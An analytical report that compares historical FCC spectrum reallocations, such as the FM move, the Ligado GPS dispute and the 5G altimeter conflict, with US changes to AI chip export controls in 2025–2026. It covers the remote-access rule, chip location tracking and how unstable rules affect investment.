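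Solar activity did carry some signals in the old band across oceans in the late 1940s, so Norton's warning had a real basis, but it was unclear how often this would ruin an FM broadcast. FM receivers suppress the weaker of two signals once the gap in strength is large enough, a property called capture. According to the Joint Technical Advisory Committee, a typical FM receiver needed the wanted signal to have about 10 times the power of the unwanted one, while television needed 10,000 times the power. Yet the FCC reassigned three-quarters of the old FM band to television, as channel 1, which was an odd choice if the band was too prone to interference for FM. In 1948 the FCC gave those frequencies to two-way radio instead.

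Commercial FM then stagnated. Kittross counts 700 stations in 1949 and 578 in 1959, while the number of AM stations rose from 1,912 to 3,326. The move was partly to blame, but television was also taking audiences and advertising from radio. The move did have one lasting benefit, which was that the new band had room for 100 channels instead of 40. By 1979 there were over 3,000 commercial FM stations.

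The FCC corrected the television plan only after interference had appeared, and by then the stations were hard to move. It moved FM early, when moving cost less, but then nobody could observe how bad the interference would have been without the move. Officials who act on a forecast of harm will often face this problem, because the record can look the same whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

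### LightSquared, Ligado and GPS

Satellite navigation shows what happens when the two sides cannot agree on how to measure harm. The Global Positioning System (GPS) uses very weak satellite signals between 1559 and 1610 megahertz, and the neighbouring frequencies carry other satellite services. In 2003 the FCC allowed satellite companies to add ground transmitters in those bands to fill gaps in their coverage, and in 2004 it authorised a predecessor of LightSquared to build some.

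LightSquared planned to go well beyond gap-filling and build a national mobile broadband network with tens of thousands of ground stations. In January 2011 the FCC approved the plan on condition that the company first deal with interference to GPS. The Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Interference Issues* (2020) explains that a ground station might overload GPS receivers even if it transmitted only on its own frequencies. The company and its opponents both submitted test results. The FCC withdrew its approval in February 2012, and LightSquared declared bankruptcy three months later.

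By requiring LightSquared to resolve the GPS problem before it began commercial service, the FCC avoided having to disconnect any customers. Investors still lost a lot of money, and they had reason to think the FCC had encouraged them with a series of permissions since 2004.

LightSquared emerged from bankruptcy in 2015 and later became Ligado. It gave up the ground frequencies closest to GPS and cut its proposed power to less than a hundredth of what it had requested in 2015. In April 2020 the FCC unanimously approved the revised plan, which left more than 20 megahertz between Ligado's ground stations and GPS. The FCC required the company to report the location of its stations and fix any interference. Twelve federal agencies had signed a memorandum on the military risks of disrupting GPS, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which manages the government's frequencies,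 asked the FCC to reconsider.

Much of the dispute was over what counted as harmful interference. GPS makers and several agencies wanted to treat any transmission that raised the noise in a receiver by one decibel, or about 26%, as harmful. Ligado wanted evidence that a receiver actually performed worse, for example by giving the wrong position. The FCC sided with Ligado because its rules define harmful interference by the effect on a service.

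Both tests have sensible reasons behind them. Engineers can measure a one-decibel rise in noise before it causes harm, and small increases from several companies can add up. But a receiver may tolerate that much extra noise without error, so the test could block a useful service without preventing any harm. Ligado's test measures the harm itself, but it requires trials of many kinds of receiver in many conditions, and some military equipment is secret.

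In 2022 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the matter at Congress's request. It expected most ordinary GPS receivers to work normally, but found that some high-precision receivers could suffer harmful interference, as could terminals for the Iridium satellite phone service. A single ruling on whether Ligado was safe for "GPS" had hidden large differences between devices.

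### Ligado's claim for $50 billion

Ligado never launched its ground network. In October 2023 it sued the US government for $39 billion in the Court of Federal Claims. It alleges that the Defense Department uses the company's frequencies for undisclosed systems, and that officials refused to help it meet the conditions in its licence. Ligado argues that the government has in effect taken its property and must pay for it.

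The company does not challenge the FCC's decision or the conditions. It argues that its licence counts as property in claims against other agencies, even if it doesn't in claims against the FCC. In November 2024 the court let most of the case proceed but dismissed a claim about a law Congress had passed to restrict the network. The judge reasoned that since the FCC can end a licence without taking property, Congress can too.

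On March 9, 2026, the Federal Circuit agreed that the lower court could hear the case but sent the property question back to it. The appeal judges found both sides' arguments too general. For instance, Ligado calls its licence exclusive, but that might mean only that the FCC has licensed nobody else for now. The Communications Act forbids any "person" to transmit without a licence, and both sides agree that the federal government is not a person under the Act's licensing rule. The president, not the FCC, has the power to assign frequencies to government stations. These provisions seem to weaken Ligado's claim, but the judges left the question open.

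Ligado filed a new complaint in September and now puts its losses at $50 billion (Neenan, 2026, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*). *Ligado Says Damages Rise To $50B In Gov't Takings Case* (Cole, 2026) attributes the increase to interest on the original sum. On October 28 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a licence brings no property rights and that the government therefore owes nothing for occupying the frequencies (Neenan, 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*). Three years after Ligado sued, there was still no final ruling on whether it had property rights in the frequencies.

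Other companies have an interest in the result, and USTelecom, a trade association, supported Ligado's argument in the appeal. If Ligado wins, it could become more expensive for one part of the government to obstruct a use that another part has approved. The FCC might keep its full power to change or end licences, because Ligado's case doesn't depend on limiting that power.

Ligado has also been trying to get some value from its frequencies through a deal with AST SpaceMobile. The frequencies would carry signals from 96 satellites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inmarsat Must Support Ligado L-Band FCC Bid, Third Circuit Rules* (2026). Aviation groups and Iridium were still objecting in August.

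### Police radios next to mobile phones

In the 1970s, the FCC took the top 14 UHF television channels, which broadcasters had barely used since 1952, and gave them to two-way radio and mobile phones. Around 800 megahertz, it interleaved channels for police and fire departments with channels for taxi firms and other businesses. This worked while every user had a similar system of one powerful transmitter on a high site.

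Then Nextel bought many of the business licences and built a mobile phone network with many low towers. By the late 1990s, police and firefighters' radios were failing near those towers. Nextel was mostly obeying its licences, but the FCC had not foreseen such a different use of the channels.

In 2004 the FCC ordered public-safety and phone channels to be moved into separate blocks. Nextel had to pay for the move, including retuning or replacing other users' radios. In return it received frequencies elsewhere that the FCC valued at $4.8 billion, and the FCC credited Nextel's costs and the frequencies it gave up against that amount. The FCC allowed three years for the work, starting in 2005, and declared it finished in April 2021.

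More than 2,000 licence holders had to change frequencies, and cities had to keep their emergency radios working during the change. Departments that help one another across city boundaries had to coordinate their moves. Changes near the Mexican border also required a new agreement between the United States and Mexico. Sprint, which merged with Nextel in 2005, spent more than $3 billion. This was the slowest of the corrections, but it made the company whose network caused the problem pay, and it kept emergency services on the air.

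### 5G and aircraft altimeters

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground, and pilots depend on it when landing in poor visibility. Altimeters use 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. In 2020 the FCC decided to let phone companies use 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz for 5G service, which left a gap of 220 megahertz. It judged that this gap was enough to protect altimeters from interference, and by early 2021 companies had bid about $81 billion for the licences.

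Some altimeters, especially older ones, can pick up strong signals from across that gap. RTCA, an organisation that develops aviation standards, warned of this in October 2020, two months before bidding began. But the government did not resolve the dispute before selling the licences. In December 2021, with the new service about to start, the Federal Aviation Administration prohibited some landings where 5G might interfere.

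AT&T and Verizon postponed their 5G launch by about six weeks, to January 2022, and kept signals weak or switched off near many airports. Airlines fitted filters or new altimeters, largely at their own expense, and AT&T and Verizon lifted most of the airport limits in July 2023. Investigators have not attributed any crash to 5G. The restrictions may have prevented one, or the altimeters may have tolerated interference better than the aviation industry feared.

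### Buying television licences back

By the 2010s phone companies wanted more of the UHF band, which television had struggled to fill. The FCC thought mobile broadband would make better use of some of the stations' frequencies, although the stations were not causing harmful interference. It could have tried to take back the frequencies when the licences expired, but broadcasters would have fought this in court and in Congress. In 2012 Congress instead authorised an incentive auction, in which stations could sell their rights.

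The FCC offered each station a high price to leave the air and lowered the offer in rounds. A station could refuse at any point and keep broadcasting, perhaps on another channel. When the FCC could no longer find a channel for a station in the smaller television band, that station's price stopped falling. Phone companies then bid for the cleared frequencies. If their bids did not cover the stations' prices, the FCC tried again with less spectrum.

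| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Price for the stations | Phone companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 megahertz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 megahertz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 megahertz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 megahertz | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

Clearing a third less spectrum reduced the price by 88%, because the FCC no longer needed the stations that were hardest to replace. Similarly, if an agency tried to buy back computing rights, the first sellers would probably be those with little use for them, and the user the agency worries about most might ask for far more.

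The auction ran from March 2016 to March 2017, and 175 stations won payments. Nearly 1,000 others changed channels by July 2020, with help from a $2.75 billion government fund. Viewers had to rescan their sets, but few needed new ones. Many sellers held licences that the government had once given to them or their predecessors for free, and some received millions of dollars for returning them.

### Comparing the tools

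| Tool | Case | How long it took | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Television, 1948 | Three and a half years | Applicants and places without a station |
| Replanning | Television, 1952 | Many UHF channels still empty after 27 years | New UHF stations |
| Forced relocation | FM radio, 1945 | Three and a half years | Stations and owners of old sets |
| Relocation paid for by the interfering company | Public-safety radio, 2004 | Almost 17 years | Nextel and Sprint |
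| Purchase | Television, 2012 | Eight years from the law to the last channel change | Phone companies |
| Revocation | LightSquared, 2012 | 13 months from approval to withdrawal | The company and its investors |

This table can't show which tool is best, because the FCC used each one on a different problem. The 
speed of revocation can't be fairly compared with that of relocation, because LightSquared had no working network to shut down, while the police radios had to keep working throughout their move. Companies also had a commercial interest in each outcome of the colour and FM disputes, so the effects of technical uncertainty are hard to separate from those of lobbying.

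The cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because they were expensive or controversial, while many licences change or expire without anyone writing about them. They therefore can't show how often regulators misjudge interference, or how often an unpublicised adjustment solves the problem. All of them come from one country, and most involve harm that ends when somebody switches off the equipment, unlike the harm from a leaked AI model.

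The cases suggest that a freeze suits an agency that suspects a problem but doesn't yet know its size, because a freeze needs little information and can begin at once. It prevents new grants from making the problem worse. But it also protects existing holders from competition, and the FCC's television freeze had no end date to force a decision. An agency that froze new computing capacity could reduce existing users' advantage by limiting their growth too, but this would delay a larger amount of useful work.

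Replanning can correct a whole system at once, whereas case-by-case changes may only move the interference to another city. The 1952 plan fixed the distances between stations, but it failed commercially because the FCC planned the transmitters and left the market to supply suitable receivers. Relocation and purchase both preserve a holder's business, and a paid move gives the holder less reason to resist. But purchase rewards people for holding on to rights they may have received for free, and it needs a buyer or a public budget.

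The FCC's legal power to revoke licences is broader than its rare use suggests. The Federal Circuit lists grounds for revocation in the Communications Act. Most involve misconduct, such as lying to the FCC, but one covers new information that would have justified refusing the licence originally. The FCC can also modify a licence whenever it judges that this would serve the public interest. When the FCC hesitates, it is usually because equipment and customers have come to depend on the licence, including many it never licensed. Opponents estimated that these included billions of devices in the GPS dispute.

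Evansville, Indiana, and Peoria, Illinois, provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In the mid-1950s both cities had only UHF stations on the air. The FCC granted a VHF permit in each, even though it was still considering whether to keep VHF competitors out. The Evansville station began broadcasting on channel 7 in September 1956, and five months later the FCC decided that the city should have only UHF. The station was legally entitled to a hearing first, which lasted until July 1961, according to *The Darkened Channels*.

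The FCC had made the Peoria permit conditional on the outcome of the review, so it could remove the VHF channel without a long hearing. Peoria remained a UHF city, while the Evansville station stayed on channel 7.

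## How compute allocations have been changed or withdrawn

The US government has revised its controls on AI chips every few months, whereas the FCC often took years to correct its radio plans. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the government dropped a worldwide quota system, allowed sales to China that it had refused, and extended its controls to chips that companies abroad had already installed. Commercial pressure, diplomacy and failed enforcement explain these changes much better than new evidence about harm does.

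### The end of the diffusion rule

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, which set quotas on AI chips for most of the world. Companies were due to start complying two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Neither reason concerns whether large clusters abroad would be dangerous. Some AI companies, most notably Nvidia, had spoken out against the rule, according to Kharon, a firm that researches trade risks.

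Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told enforcement officials to ignore the AI Diffusion Rule. But its text stayed in the regulations, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, and the formal repeal came only in November 2026. For 18 months, companies had to plan around a rule that nobody enforced. The administration promised a replacement, then withdrew one in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*.

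Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the withdrawal also left it unclear whether this requirement still applied. The bureau did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026.

Deals with individual governments replaced quotas. In *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean describes a preliminary commitment by the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 Nvidia GPUs a year through 2027. Even if each GPU counts as one H100, a single year's purchase would be about ten times the diffusion rule's country cap for 2025 to 2027, though that cap did not cover approved cloud companies. Bean doubts that the Commerce Department has enough staff to negotiate many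 such deals and enforce them.

### Opening the Chinese market to the H200

The United States changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once during 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, to meet American limits. The government banned its sale to China anyway, then allowed it again in July. In November the White House refused to let Nvidia sell a scaled-down version of a newer chip, although Chinese customers already had samples, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025).

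That same month, after trade talks with China, the bureau suspended its "Affiliates Rule" for a year. The rule had extended trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on certain American blacklists, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). The bureau had written the rule to close a loophole, which it then reopened for diplomatic reasons.

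On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to Pillsbury (2026). The January 2026 rule put this into effect, limiting shipments to China to half the American shipments and requiring tests and customer checks. The bureau expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that shutting American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Trump changed course after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The official justification was also commercial. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to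 China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### What officials approved and what arrived

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The bureau had approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The largest named buyers were internet companies.

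| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 |
| Didi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Several buyers each got 75,000 chips from a single supplier, which suggests that officials capped how many chips each supplier could sell to each buyer. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 31% of the total, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had seriously reviewed the security risks. Nvidia replied that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

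Far fewer chips reached China than the approvals allowed. By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing was delaying them because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips. In November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, though several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

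Nvidia's accounts also suggest that deliveries were modest. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At the asking price used earlier, about $41,000 a chip, that would be some 59,000 chips, or 7% of the number approved. Nvidia may charge less, which would mean it sold more chips, but the revenue would still be hard to reconcile with 600,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

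On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Huang had resigned the week before, and the company was under pressure over its dealings with China. It was also giving up little, because China had largely refused to take delivery, according to a CSET researcher's comment to TechCrunch cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even when a sale is licensed, the seller or the importing country can still prevent it, and in this case they held back more chips than the licensing agency's conditions did.

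### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. The bureau had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

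A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give companies based in China, or in other places under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s, less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a buyer import each year as a small order. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would take just over a year to reach the European training threshold.

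The rule covers chips that are already installed. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve a local bank, and in 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company:

1. The operator adds up the capacity that the Chinese company would get: 1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP.
2. This exceeds 12 million, so the new use falls under the rule. With 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, it would not.
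3. Although no chip moves, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia.
4. The operator must get an American licence before it starts the service, even if another company originally imported the chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must warn new recipients about this duty when shipping chips without a licence. The operator can't avoid the limit by spreading work over several data centres that function as one, because the bureau adds their capacity together. A licence is also needed if a permitted customer uses the chips to train models for companies in the restricted group.

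Data centres that already provide more than the limit must get a licence within 90 days to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until February 17, 2027. Officials will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so existing customers may keep some of their access. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

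The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and its supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had warned 18 months earlier that controls on one group of countries would push smuggling into another. After the Biden administration restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and Carnegie suggested that Latin America might follow.

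The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over rented computing. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, and the bureau went ahead without it. WilmerHale also found that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

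The immediate trigger for the new rule was a failure of enforcement. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict the company. Trump suggested that the department may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the new rule came out days later.

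It is unclear how much the rule will reduce total computing. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress said the rule would have no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule will change who gets the capacity without leaving much of it idle.

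### Measures in the defence bill

Congress may soon limit the president's freedom to change these controls. Eastland reported on December 4, 2026, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed the day before to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The final text was still to come, and both chambers had to pass it.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains measures against remote access.
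- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act deals with the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply controls to their companies directly. A late change lets those companies service restricted machines already in China if Washington gives permission.

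According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which would make them harder to loosen.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to keep the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026), but the bill then stalled for more than ten months. By December 2026 the Megaspeed affair had weakened Nvidia's position, though Huang had returned as chief executive after 11 days. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* expects a possible confrontation with Trump, and a new attempt in the next Congress if this one fails.

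### What prompted each change

| Date | Change | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Government stops the diffusion rule | Commercial pressure and diplomacy |
| July 2025 | Government allows H20 sales to China again | Probably commercial pressure |
| November 2025 | Bureau suspends the Affiliates Rule | Diplomacy |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Government opens H200 sales | Commercial pressure and diplomacy |
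| May 2026 | Bureau confirms limits on Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Confusion after the diffusion rule's withdrawal |
| November 2026 | Bureau restricts remote access | Enforcement failure |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops licensed sales to China | Unexplained, but probably political pressure |
| December 2026 | Congress prepares tighter controls | Enforcement failure |

None of these eight changes was mainly a response to new evidence that somebody had used AI chips to cause harm. The November 2026 rule comes closest. Shortly before it appeared, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US government bars from export to China. Officials who want to keep China behind in AI see such models as a harm in themselves. But DePue's finding was about who had used the chips,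 and did not show that anyone had used the models for a cyberattack or a weapon.

The four changes of 2025 and January 2026 all loosened controls, and officials justified none of them by showing that the danger was smaller than they had thought. This tally relies on public statements and news reports. Officials may have acted on secret intelligence, and an agency that wants to help an industry has reason to give other motives.

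### What a government can take back

Computing capacity is easiest to withdraw before the chips leave the factory. The bureau can refuse a licence or revoke one it has already granted, so most of the 879,868 approvals gave buyers little assurance. Nvidia could stop its sales with one announcement. A public agency can similarly end access to computing time by letting a grant expire.

Rented time is almost as easy to end. The provider keeps the machines, so it can close an account, subject to its contract, and rent the same chips to someone else. A foreign government has to work through that provider, as the bureau does with its licence requirement.

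| What the user has | Who can withdraw it | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| An order for chips | The licensing agency or the seller | Earlier deliveries |
| Rented computing time | The cloud provider, sometimes on a government's orders | Models and data already copied |
| A public grant | The awarding agency | Published results and trained models |
| Delivered chips | The owner or the government of the country where they are | Models and data copied elsewhere |
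| A finished model | Nobody, once copies have spread | Everything |

Chips are much harder to recover once they have reached their buyer. The government of the country where they sit has the most power over them, and China has used that power. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed, while officials would judge more advanced projects case by case. Beijing wanted to help Chinese chip makers, but the order shows that a government can force data centres to remove installed chips, and that even a powerful government hesitates to do so once construction is well under way.

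The US government has no such power over a building in Malaysia. Its main threat is to withhold the next generation of chips. Operators that continue to serve Chinese customers without a licence may face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company that expects to replace its chips in five or six years therefore has good reason to comply, but a shell company set up for a single shipment does not.

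A finished model is harder to withdraw than access to compute. If the four Chinese companies did train their models on rented Blackwells, ending the rental in February 2027 would hinder their next models but not affect the existing ones. Policymakers in Washington have discussed restricting Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. They could ban American companies from using such models, but they could not delete copies in other countries.

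### Tracking chips after delivery

A government has to know where diverted chips are before it can act against them. The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track advanced processors sold abroad and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for American audits.

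One general way to check a location is to send the chip a coded question from a server at a known place and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer returns after t milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

away along the cable. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore that gets such an answer can be fairly sure that the chip is not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also cause delay.

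Location checks have other limits. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot respond, so inspectors have to decide how long a chip can go without responding before they treat it as suspicious. Older chips may lack the necessary features. The checks also locate only the chip and not its user, so they cannot detect someone in Beijing using a chip in Malaysia remotely. Finding a smuggled chip does not recover it, though it can show officials which distributor to cut off.

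### Whether frequent changes deter investment

Companies complain that they cannot plan around rules that change so often. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware that existing business was largely continuing as normal. But companies found it hard to decide whether to build in a country that the US government might restrict a month or a year later.

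A simple calculation shows how much such a risk can matter. Suppose a company pays $68 million for 1,000 Blackwell Ultra chips and expects to earn $15 million a year from them, after running costs, for six years. Its profit would be $22 million. If there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that a new rule shuts out its customers for good, the expected earnings fall to

$15 million × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) = $70.3 million,

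and the expected profit to $2.3 million. At 12% a year the company should expect a loss. The example assumes that the chips then stand idle. In a shortage like that of 2026 the owner could probably find other customers, so the deterrent should be weaker than these figures suggest.

In Southeast Asia, some companies have held back, while others have rushed to build and make money before the rules change again, according to Tom's Hardware. The region attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025. Uncertainty about the rules may therefore speed up the purchases that a government is considering restricting, which is a serious drawback when it cannot recover chips after delivery.

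But fixed rules would preserve early mistakes. Kessler made this point when he defended the H200 decision, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The diffusion rule had several flaws that a revision could have fixed. To hinder shell companies, Carnegie proposed cutting the small-order limit from about 1,700 H100s per company to 300, then doubling it each year for three years as chips improved. It also proposed a higher limit for India and better terms for partners such as Israel and Poland.

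Under Carnegie's doubling limit, companies would know about increases years ahead. After the H20 decision, John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, proposed a different moving limit. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes his plan to allow exports of chips only slightly better than the best China can make in quantity. Companies could roughly predict that limit by watching Chinese factories. But officials would have to estimate China's output correctly, and the limit would rise with Chinese manufacturing even if the chips turned out to be more dangerous than anyone expected.
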